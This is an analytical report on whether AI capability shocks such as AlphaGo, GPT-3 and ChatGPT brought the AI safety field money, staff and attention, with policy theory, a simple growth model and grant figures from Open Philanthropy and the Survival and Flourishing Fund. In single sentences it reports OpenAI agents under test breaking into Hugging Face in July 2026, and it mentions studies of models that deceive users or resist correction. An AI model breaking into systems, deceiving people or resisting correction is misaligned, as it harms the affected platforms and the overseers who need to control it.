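# Capability shocks and the growth of AI safety funding, staff and attention

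## What a capability shock is and what makes up the AI safety field

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. One of its oldest organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from 2000. The field now includes charities, university groups, teams inside AI companies and government institutes. Since 2000, AI has mostly improved in small steps, but occasionally a single result has startled people who had paid AI little attention. In 2016 a program beat one of the world's best Go players, and in 2022 ChatGPT, a free chatbot, could write passable essays. *Timeline of AI safety*, a public chronology of the field, credits ChatGPT with raising the profile of both AI and AI safety. It is harder to tell whether such moments also brought the field money and staff, how much they brought and whether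 it lasted. The answers depend on which moments are counted and who is counted as part of the field.

### Defining the shock

A capability shock is a sudden, widely noticed jump in what AI systems can do that can be dated to a release, a match or a published result. The date makes it possible to compare the AI safety field before and after the jump. Wide notice matters because donors and graduate students can only respond to a jump they have heard about.

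A capability shock need not cause harm, unlike an accident or a security breach. The OECD, in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, uses "incident" for actual harm from AI and "hazard" for potential harm. Writers on AI risk also use the term "warning shot", which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, describes as a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment". AlphaGo's win at Go was a capability shock but not a disaster. Some events fit both categories. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which was a breach that also demonstrated a capability. This report classes it as an incident because it is dated by the breach.

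Books and open letters can raise alarm without any change in the technology. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and an open letter on AI followed in 2015. According to the chronology, AI safety gained mainstream attention in both years, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Guest's *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* proposes a term that covers all these causes. A risk awareness moment is the point after which the people who matter are worried enough about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible. Either a book or an AI system's failure could cause one. The concept is useful for planning policy, but it defines the event by its effect. Anyone who identified shocks by the concern they caused would always find that shocks cause concern. A capability shock should therefore be defined as a jump in capability that people notice, whether or not anyone acts on safety afterwards.

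Gradual progress is the hardest of the three to distinguish from a shock, because a shock can occur even when the underlying trend is perfectly smooth. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for real breaks in the history of technology and measures them in years. It extends the past rate of progress and calculates how early the new result arrived. For example, if a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, an invention that takes it to 800 now delivers a hundred years' progress in five, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts ignored breaks of less than ten years.

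Some famous moments in AI were not breaks by that test. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped set off the boom in deep learning, did not meet the ten-year threshold, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with. The rating of the best chess program did not meet it at any time between 1984 and 2018 either, even though a computer beat the world champion in a match during that period.

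The chess case also suggests why people perceive a sudden jump when progress is steady. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* retells an observation by Andy Jones of Anthropic: chess engines gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later. These figures are rough, since under the standard rating formula a swing that size takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at that pace. People notice when a capability passes a threshold they care about, and steady progress passes each threshold only once.

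Someone can expect smooth progress and still expect shocks. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is based on the expectation that ordinary scaling of computing power and data will not produce a large discontinuity. This expectation allows for sudden improvements if they are limited to a narrow skill and no model goes from very poor to reliable at a task in a single step. Many releases that make headlines would fit within those limits.

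Surprise also depends on what people expected, and they have tended to expect less progress than occurred. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects cases in which progress exceeded the predictions of professional forecasters and, by a wider margin, those of AI experts. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems released in November 2024, the best score went from 2% to 25% within months.

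An AI development can attract wide notice without mattering much technically, and an important one can attract little. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay on AI politics, cites the wide release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a case of self-reinforcing media reaction to a fairly marginal technical event. Leicht also describes the opposite case, in which AI reduces junior jobs slightly with each cohort and no single month's figures deserve a headline. R1 fits the definition of a capability shock, though only weakly because the jump was small. The slow loss of jobs doesn't fit it, even though it may eventually matter a great deal.

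### GPT-3 and ChatGPT: a shock to whom?

In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and many in the field saw GPT-3 as the moment when everything changed. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, remembered the period as "like we had a secret". Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show his group that the model was a party trick, but reported back that it was much more. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on his students' dissertation topics and thought he could redo five years of a student's work in a month.

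GPT-3 stayed fairly obscure until ChatGPT was released. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) covers tweets about generative AI tools from GPT-3's release up to 2 May 2023. It reports about 498,000 tweets on GPT-3 over nearly three years, or some 470 a day, and 5.98 million on ChatGPT over five months, or about 39,000 a day. The GPT-3 figure probably includes tweets from people who looked it up only after ChatGPT had made it famous. Twitter is a poor sample of the public, but a gap of about eighty to one is large enough to allow for considerable sampling error.

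ChatGPT contained little that was new to specialists. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022, using the same methods as an earlier system, InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. The novelty was largely the free chat window. The response surprised even OpenAI. The software developer Willison (2023) quotes a report that staff bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the tool reached a million users in five days. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted an average of 132 articles on AI a month in its sample of news sites during the half-year before the release, and 842 a month after it.

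GPT-3 was mainly a shock to specialists and ChatGPT to the public, but interviews show that ChatGPT shocked some specialists too. At a leading language-processing conference a week after ChatGPT's launch, researchers were asking one another whether the conference would be the last, and Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems his colleagues worked on had disappeared in a day. Callison-Burch felt prepared because he had already experienced a similar shock with GPT-3. The same release can therefore shock some specialists and not others. To understand how a shock affects a field's growth, it is useful to ask whether it reached the people who could have acted on it: researchers who might change topic, donors, civil servants and voters.

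### The shocks by date

- March 2016: AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beats Lee Sedol by four games to one.
- 11 June 2020: OpenAI releases GPT-3 to a limited group of users.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, free to the public.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a markedly stronger model.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI previews o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers.
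- 20 January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software, and with it the model Claude Mythos Preview.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces that an internal model has disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture.
- 20 November 2026: an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

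The entries for o1 and R1 reflect a change in method more than a single achievement. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes recent gains mainly to step-by-step reasoning and techniques that improve a model's answers while it runs, and less to training larger models.

Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, arrived over many releases, so any single date for their arrival is partly a convention. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a convenient marker because its public announcement centred on advanced hacking skill.

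The mathematical results pose the opposite problem, because there are almost too many dates to choose from. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the May announcement shook the mathematical world. By 1 August, OpenAI had solved ten more problems for under $2,000 each, none of which had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade (Willison, 2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a new solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, would have been huge news in November if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had not come out the same day. Euronews covered that proof for general readers three days later in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

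*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on public reactions to AI, says that AlphaGo and ChatGPT stood out clearly, whereas major leaps now come from month to month. If that is right, the definition works best on the earlier half of the list, because a jump that comes three weeks after another has no quiet period before it to use as a baseline.

### The field and how to measure it

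Independent nonprofits such as MIRI are the oldest part of the field. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, two nonprofits that do technical work, came to prominence in 2021. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, founded in 2016, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown, founded in 2019, which works on policy. The leading AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Governments joined last, when Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023. A few funders support much of this work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus in 2016, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

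The field's boundaries are unclear. The chronology includes Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI in the field's funding, though OpenAI later produced half the shocks listed above. Anthropic employs people to work on safety and also builds increasingly capable models. A computer scientist who studies how to make models robust may do the same work as someone at a safety nonprofit without ever calling it "safety".

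Five measures give some grip on the field's size, and each has its own way of misleading.

Money is the most concrete measure, but companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so totals are skewed towards charities. Analysts usually count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount split among part-timers. They have to guess what fraction to include of an institute that also does other work. Organisations are easy to date and count, but a two-person project and a government institute each count as one. Papers take months or years to appear, and once a topic is in fashion, researchers may label work they would have done anyway as "safety". Attention, measured by searches, news stories and poll answers, changes within days, but people can follow AI risk closely without ever working in the field or funding it.

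Funding figures also depend on whether they count commitments, which are money promised in a given year, or spending, which is money used in that year. CSET started in 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. A table of commitments would show $55 million in 2019 and nothing for the next four years. If the centre spent the grant evenly, a table of spending would show $11 million every year. Neither the drop to zero in 2020 nor the steady spending would be a response to that year's capability shock, the release of GPT-3.

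Any of the five may also grow more slowly than AI as a whole. Safety share is safety work as a fraction of all AI work. To take invented numbers, if safety papers double from 1,000 to 2,000 while all AI papers triple from 50,000 to 150,000, safety's share falls from 2% to 1.3%. If a fixed amount of research would make AI safe, the absolute number matters more than the share. But if every new system needs its own testing and repair, a falling share means that safety work is not keeping up with the need for it, even though the field is growing.

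### Growth after a shock and growth because of it

A café repaints its front in May and sells twice as many iced coffees in June. June is warmer than May, which could also explain the increase. To isolate the effect of the paint, the owner would need to know how many iced coffees the café would have sold that June with its old front, which can't be observed.

That missing comparison, what would have happened to the field without the shock, is called the counterfactual. The warm weather is a confounder, another cause that acted at the same time and could explain the same growth. A café owner can compare the café with the unpainted place across the road, but there is only one AI safety field, and every shock on the list affected all of it.

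Confounders can make a capability shock seem to have increased AI safety funding. Tallinn's grants, many of them for AI safety, rose steeply to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, the year after GPT-3 was released. According to the chronology, they rose because the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had shot up and Tallinn had made a pledge in 2020 about future giving. Confounders can also hide an effect. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its collapse ended the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder of AI safety. Even if ChatGPT had led other donors to give more, total funding might still have fallen.

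Existing growth also makes a shock's effect hard to identify, and this problem is easier to miss. A field whose staff grows by 20% every year will have more staff after any event, so the effect has to be measured as a departure from the earlier growth path. That departure may be a temporary change, a lasting shift in staff numbers, or a faster growth rate.

Some events are hard to classify as either effects of a shock or confounders. In March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a pause in the training of more powerful systems. If GPT-4 prompted the letter, the attention the letter received is part of the shock's effect. If the institute would have published it that spring anyway, the letter is a confounder. The dates fit both explanations, and only the people who wrote the letter could say which is closer to the truth.

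## Theory of why a shock could enlarge a field and why the gain could fade

Dates alone can't show whether GPT-4 prompted the pause letter, and the same is true of most of the growth that followed a capability shock. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied the similar question of why a subject that governments ignored for years suddenly gets laws, offices and money, and how much of that survives once the public loses interest. Four of their theories give different answers, which suggest what to look for in the records of AI safety.

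### Attention fades but institutions tend to stay

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs tried to work out how long Americans would keep caring about pollution. He thought that public interest in most domestic problems follows a regular "issue-attention cycle". For a long time, only experts and a few campaigners worry. Then dramatic events bring on "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", when people are frightened but confident that somebody can fix the problem soon. They lose that confidence as they learn how much a fix would cost and that they might have to pay for it. Some get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem or get bored, and by then another problem has usually begun to alarm the public.

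Downs was more optimistic about what remains after the excitement fades. While it lasts, governments create agencies and programmes, which he wrote "almost always persist". He therefore expected a problem that had been through the cycle to get more effort than one the public never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of America's War on Poverty and still existed in 1972. A successor agency replaced it in 1975 and Congress abolished the successor in 1981, but Head Start, the office's preschool programme, continued after both were gone.

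If AI safety follows this pattern, news coverage and searches should jump after a shock and then fall back, while staff and budgets fall much less. New institutes should also appear quickly. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, measured policy activity by changes in the organisation of the US federal government and found that this activity peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. The pattern would not explain an AI institute that opened five years after a shock.

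*Environment an enduring concern*, from Resources for the Future, reviewed a decade of polls. Pollution had largely dropped out of people's answers when pollsters asked them to name the country's biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment had held up. Polls that ask about top concerns can therefore show a collapse in interest even when polls about support do not.

Downs expected a problem to go through the cycle only if it hurts a minority, usually under 15% of the population, arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and has no lasting power to excite. Today's harms from AI arguably meet the first two conditions, but AI keeps producing new spectacles, which could revive attention long after pollution would have lost it. Downs also thought conditions were usually at their worst before the public noticed them. If AI systems become more dangerous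 as they become more capable, the worst would come later, perhaps after the public has tired of the subject.

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1993) explains more fully why a burst of attention can have permanent effects. It describes "policy monopolies", in which a small group of officials and experts controls a subject and a favorable image of their work keeps outsiders away. Most of the time, negative feedback protects the group by dampening disturbances. Occasionally, outsiders persuade enough people to see the subject differently. Other institutions then claim a role in it, which makes the new view more credible and draws in still more institutions. Baumgartner (2012) compares this process to a snowball. In this pattern, called punctuated equilibrium, policy changes a lot in a short time and then settles into small adjustments around a new level.

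On this theory, a large enough shock should leave AI safety permanently bigger, though something other than safety might grow instead. Baumgartner and Jones write of "waves of enthusiasm" that create institutions while hardly anyone objects. They also list the ideas that best protect a policy monopoly, among them progress, economic growth and independence from foreign domination. AI companies can appeal to all of these. A shock could just as well create ministries that promote AI, and those would be equally likely to last.

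### Who is ready when the shock comes

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. It describes three "streams" that run mostly independently: problems that compete for notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. Major change becomes possible when the three meet in a "policy window". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that many windows open but most close before anyone can exploit them, since attention often moves on before there is time to design a solution from scratch, so the people who succeed already have one. Kingdon describes them as people who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*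 (2025), an essay on Washington, goes further and argues that most policies that lay outside the accepted range of debate come about because advocates skilfully exploit a crisis.

The gain from a shock would then depend heavily on what the field had prepared. By the time ChatGPT appeared, AI safety had policy centres, draft proposals and funders with staff to assess applications, and it had far less of this when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. A bigger response to ChatGPT could therefore reflect six more years of preparation as well as a bigger shock, and a simple comparison of the two events can't separate the two causes.

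Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event", for the push that a problem sometimes needs to get noticed. Thomas Birkland narrowed it in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. In Birkland's definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, give in full, a potential focusing event:

- is sudden and relatively rare;
- does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm;
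- concentrates that actual or possible harm on a particular place or community of interest;
- becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time.

ChatGPT meets only some of these conditions. It was sudden, and ministers and the public heard of it within the same few weeks, but the catastrophe that safety researchers feared would affect everyone rather than one town or trade. GPT-3 also fails the condition that everyone learn of the event at about the same time, since specialists knew of it long before most of the public. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 fits better because it had an identifiable victim.

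Kingdon's original, looser idea of a focusing event may suit capability shocks better. It included disasters and also symbols such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) recounts that Kingdon thought such symbols reinforce something already under way and seldom start it. Birkland would drop symbols from the definition because they have no clear time or place. ChatGPT has a clear date but otherwise resembles the scanner more than an oil spill. If it worked the same way, it would have sped up growth where people were already uneasy, which is the hardest kind of effect to distinguish from an existing trend.

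The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but even a true focusing event may achieve little. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to create openings for policy change, while repeated experience of the same problem did. They add that many of the laws that follow disasters send more money to existing institutions. In AI safety, that would mean larger grants to established organisations and few new ones. Birkland points out that opponents can also slow the process until alarm gives way to arguments about cost. Nobody can tell beforehand how much an event will matter, and Birkland's own studies looked for effects over the following two years.

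### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that any shock would change people's minds about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Five of eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

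Yudkowsky concludes that people in such situations fear looking foolish more than wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

The argument continues that there will be signs of AGI before it arrives, but none will serve as an alarm because every sign will be open to dispute. When a machine does something impressive, the task may have been easier than people thought. Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 taught researchers more about chess than about general intelligence. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo more seriously because it used fairly general methods, but he admitted that nobody could know whether it meant AGI was ten years away. Some leading scientists had said what would convince them that AGI was near, such as seeing how to build it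 with their current tools, but by then there would be little time left to prepare.

People who put things off tend to keep putting them off. In MIRI's early days, people who had donated the year before usually donated again, while those who had planned to give "next year" were often still planning to. If that holds for AI safety in general, a shock would bring more support from people who are already committed but few new supporters.

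The best evidence for Yudkowsky's view is that earlier candidates for an alarm produced no general agreement. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, and AI has since managed them all. The replies give more reason to hope that individuals will respond. One reader pointed out under Yudkowsky's essay that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so researchers could perhaps train themselves to respond to a milestone agreed in advance. Another had expected AI to master Go shortly before the end, and became far more worried when it did.

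That second reader matters more to the growth of a small field than the lack of a general alarm does. A field of 1,000 people doubles if another 1,000 join, whatever everyone else believes, and three in four students who were alone in the smoky room acted. Yudkowsky gives good reasons why no shock would settle the argument about AGI, but they are weaker reasons to expect that shocks bring no recruits.

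### From a shock to a job

Several decisions lie between a model's release and a new post in AI safety, and the gain can stall at any of them.

A shock can change beliefs about timing. A researcher who expects AGI in sixty years can reasonably leave its safety to the next generation. If a new model cuts that estimate to fifteen years, the problem falls within the researcher's own career. But the shorter estimate is a reason to work on safety only for people who already think advanced AI could be dangerous. Others may decide to join an AI company instead.

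Recruitment also gets easier once friends, parents and supervisors have tried a chatbot, because a student who wants to work on AI risk has less to explain to them. Applications can rise within weeks, but staff numbers take longer to grow because new people need salaries and experienced supervisors. A surge of applicants may therefore add little to headcount for a year or two.

Donors may also have more to give. Jaan Tallinn, who invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic, gets richer when AI companies rise in value, whether or not the latest model has caused new worry. If a model's release raises the value of AI shares, that rise is part of the release's effect, unlike the Ethereum boom. The added wealth would reach the field slowly, since donors have to sell shares before they can give the money away.

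Political demand follows the route Kingdon described, in which voters worry, ministers want something to announce, and officials choose a proposal that is already prepared. Governments can spend more than most charities, but they hire from the same small pool of specialists. A new institute may fill its posts with people who already worked on AI safety, which would add an organisation to the field but hardly any staff.

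Finally, a new model gives researchers something to study. They can test whether a capable language model deceives its users or resists correction, where previously they could only theorise. This effect depends on researchers having access to a model, however well known it is. Safety researchers were already working with models from the GPT-3.5 series before ChatGPT made them famous, so ChatGPT should have added little in this way and GPT-3 a good deal more.

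The same shock can also erode the gain. Investors watch the same demonstrations as donors and have far more money, so safety's share of AI work can fall. A company that sees a rival succeed has a reason to cut testing short, and a government may start to treat AI as a race against other countries. AI companies also compete to hire people who understand large models, including those who work on safety. Some safety staff shift to product work without leaving their team. If managers ask a safety team to stop a chatbot from insulting customers before next month's launch, the team keeps its name but has less time for other work.

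### Pulse, step and slope change

A small model shows how these forces combine:

Field size next year = (1 − a) × size now + new hires

Suppose 15% of people leave the field each year (*a* = 0.15), and a shock brings in 200 extra people once, after which hiring returns to normal. The result is a pulse, a rise that fades. Of the 200 extra people, 170 remain after one year and about 89 (200 × 0.85⁵) after five.

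Now suppose the shock brings in no crowd but permanently lets the field hire 30 more people a year. The gain grows until the 15% of extra staff who leave each year number 30, which matches the extra hires. It then levels off at 30 ÷ 0.15 = 200 people, so the shock produces a step, meaning a lasting rise.

In a slope change, the growth rate rises and stays higher. That can happen if hiring depends on the field's size, as it would if each team trained its own recruits. A field of 1,000 people that hires 35% of its size and loses 15% each year grows by 20%. If a shock lifts hiring to 40%, growth rises to 25%. The table shows how many more people the field would have in each case than without the shock.

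| Years after the shock | Pulse: 200 people once | Step: 30 more hires a year | Slope change: growth of 25%, up from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 170 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 104 | 96 | 368 |
| 5 | 89 | 111 | 563 |
| 10 | 39 | 161 | 3,121 |

After four years, the gains from the pulse and the step are almost the same size. ChatGPT came out four years ago, so on these figures a single count of staff today could not show which one occurred. A series of counts could, because the gain from the pulse would be shrinking and the gain from the step would be growing.

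Two changes to the assumptions would alter this result greatly. If hiring depends on the field's size, the 200 newcomers help to recruit others, and the gain grows with the field. A field of 1,200 that grows by 20% a year stays one year ahead of a field of 1,000 growing at the same rate. But if the 200 would have joined the following year anyway, the shock only brought their arrival forward, and the gain disappears within about a year.

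The share of people who leave each year, *a*, can also change. With *a* at 0.15, a field that hires 150 people a year settles at 1,000 people. If a shock raises hiring to 180 a year but offers from AI companies raise *a* to 0.20, the field settles at 180 ÷ 0.20 = 900, so it ends up smaller despite hiring more people.

### The case for releasing capable models early

Some people argue that AI companies should release capable models early because shocks wake society up. The argument needs several premises:

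1. Society will not prepare for a danger that only the builders of AI have seen.
2. A product that people can try for themselves persuades them better than papers and forecasts do.
3. Enough of the people it persuades will then work on safety or press for regulation.
4. The rush of investment into AI will come sooner or later, and it is better to have it while models are weak and there is still time to impose rules.

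The contrast between GPT-3 and ChatGPT supports the premise that people are persuaded by trying things for themselves. The claim that persuaded people will turn to safety is weaker, because a popular product also persuades investors, and most of their money goes into making AI more capable.

The main objection is that a release that starts the rush early may also bring dangerous systems early. Suppose a field of 1,000 people has fifteen years before such systems exist, which allows 15,000 person-years of work. If a release brings the date forward by three years, the field must average 1,250 people over the remaining twelve to do as much, a rise of 25%. If the date was only six years off, losing three years would require the field to double. In general, if *T* is the number of years left and *d* the number lost, the field must grow by a fraction *d* ÷ (*T* − *d*) to do the same amount of work,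 so the same loss requires more growth when dangerous systems are closer.

If 15% of people leave each year, a pulse of 200 extra people supplies about 1,333 person-years before the gain dies out, which would make up for only sixteen lost months in a field of 1,000. A step or a slope change could make up for much more, so the argument for early release depends on how long the response lasts.

Counting person-years may undervalue early release, because work on a capable model could be worth more than the same hours on a weak one, and a good law might do more than hundreds of researchers. Defenders also say that a rival would soon have released something similar, so any one release loses little time. That may be true, but the rival's release would then soon have shocked the public too, so the earlier release also adds little warning.

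## What grant records show about money from 2017 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety research seem to have peaked in 2021 or 2022 and then fallen, just as the public discovered chatbots. They surged in 2025 and 2026. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has given the field more than any other charity, so if ChatGPT brought money into AI safety, the effect should appear in its accounts.

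### Open Philanthropy's grants by year

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety, or 12% of its total giving. Half of those grants were for less than about $257,000, but the average was $1.67 million, so a few large grants can make up most of a year's total. In 2017, for example, its technical grants came to about $43 million, of which $30 million went to OpenAI.

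No single source covers the whole period using one definition. The table shows the best available figures alongside those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Jaan Tallinn gives most of his grants.

| Year | Open Philanthropy: technical research | Open Philanthropy: technical research, security and field-building | SFF: all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $82 million | no figure | $19 million |
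| 2022 | $62 million | no figure | $18 million |
| 2023 | $43 million | no figure | $42 million |
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million | $24 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million | $35 million |
| 2026 | no figure | over $1 billion expected | $20–40 million planned |

The technical figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which excludes policy grants. These totals also exclude grants for testing what models can do. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the funder itself and include those grants. The 2021 figure and the SFF series come from a dataset of the field's history, compiled in 2026, that lists 323 dated events with a source for each. The dataset lists individual grants separately from donors' yearly totals because adding the two would count the same dollars twice. Open Philanthropy's individual grants add up to $177 million,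 while its yearly totals add up to about $305 million, so the list of individual grants is missing much of its giving.

The individual grants in that dataset add up to about $59 million for 2020 and 2021 and $242 million for 2022 and 2023. This increase is weaker evidence of a response to ChatGPT than it first appears, because the British government's £100 million for an AI taskforce makes up about half of the later sum, and donors had promised part of the rest before ChatGPT came out.

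The dataset's total for Open Philanthropy in 2016 is $6.56 million, exactly what *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) estimated for the whole field that year. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. Open Philanthropy's total is money promised, most of it in a two-year grant of $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Farquhar added up what more than 50 organisations spent during the year, including the cost of safety researchers at Google DeepMind. A series that ran from one figure to the other would therefore be meaningless.

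Any effect of ChatGPT on funding would be hard to detect because the earlier trend is very uncertain. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fits a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021, after adjusting 107 grants for inflation. The totals rose by $9.3 million a year on average, but they varied so much that the 90% confidence interval for the slope runs from slightly below zero to about $19 million. A forecast for 2023 based on that line could easily be wrong by tens of millions of dollars, so a rise or fall of that size would prove little about ChatGPT's effect.

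### Why technical grants fell after ChatGPT

Part of the fall comes from counting multi-year grants in full when they are promised, as with CSET's five-year grant. In 2021, Open Philanthropy promised CHAI another $11 million, also over five years. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, it announced a batch of grants worth $14.5 million (*Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, 2022), nearly a quarter of the 2022 total.

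The size of the fall also depends on whether tests of models count as safety work. *Brief analysis* excluded tests, which took about two-thirds of the 2024 money, and found a drop of more than 80% between 2022 and 2024, to a projected $10.8 million. The funder's own total for 2024, which includes tests, is $46 million, about a quarter below the 2022 figure. Safety researchers use tests to find out which dangers are real, so a count without them misses much of what the field was doing by 2024, though there is a case for excluding them because a test can reveal a dangerous model without making it safer.

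Some of the fall is real, and a drop in donors' wealth is an obvious possible cause. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* says that a stock market decline reduced the charity's assets and made it change its plans halfway through 2022. Then FTX collapsed in November, and projects that had counted on its money needed other donors. Coefficient Giving responded by pausing most new commitments on AI risk, pandemics and related community work. *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* attributes the pause to more projects competing for the charity's money and a fall in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company. The pause lasted only weeks, but ChatGPT came out during it, so the field's main donor was working out how much more selective it had to be just as the public was becoming interested.

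Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, though, because the charity's giving across all causes kept growing. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports totals of roughly $400 million in 2021, over $650 million in 2022 and more than $750 million in 2023. Technical AI safety's share of that giving therefore shrank. Grants for AI governance rose from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023, but that increase began before ChatGPT and offset less than half of the decline in technical grants.

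Alexander Berger, the charity's chief executive, later gave a simpler explanation in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). He called the rate of spending in 2024 "too slow" and gave two reasons. The charity had struggled to hire senior people to run the programme, and a search for an experienced outsider had failed. It was also disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants, and was slow to notice that better models had made such research more useful. His account is fairly credible, since a chief executive has little reason to invent such a failure. If it is right, ChatGPT did not increase these grants for two years because the charity had few people to assess them and those in charge doubted they were worth making.

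### Five figures for 2024

Depending on the source, Open Philanthropy gave AI safety $28 million, $46 million, about $50 million, $63.6 million or $168 million in 2024, though these figures are easier to reconcile than they look.

The lowest figure, $28 million, comes from *Brief analysis*, which covers non-policy grants in the public database, sorted mostly by name, for only part of the year. Tests made up 68% of that total, which leaves about $9 million for everything else. The full-year projection for the rest was $10.8 million, so the count must have stopped after about ten months. At the same rate, the full-year total would have been about $34 million.

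Berger put technical commitments at "roughly $50 million", and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million. Grants that entered the database late or never could explain the remaining gap of $12 million to $16 million. The database generally leaves out money that the charity directs on behalf of donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Those other donors supplied about 15% of what the charity raised or directed across all causes that year.

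The $63.6 million figure dates from January 2025, when the data behind the *Overview* was updated to include all of 2024. It includes AI safety grants beyond technical research, but only those in the public records. Counted the same way, the main funders together gave $111 million, 57% of it from Open Philanthropy.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the highest figure, $168 million. This figure also covers security, which includes protecting models from theft, and field-building, which includes courses, fellowships and help for people who want to change career. If the total includes the $46 million for technical research, security and field-building received about $122 million, and scope is by far the largest source of disagreement between the figures.

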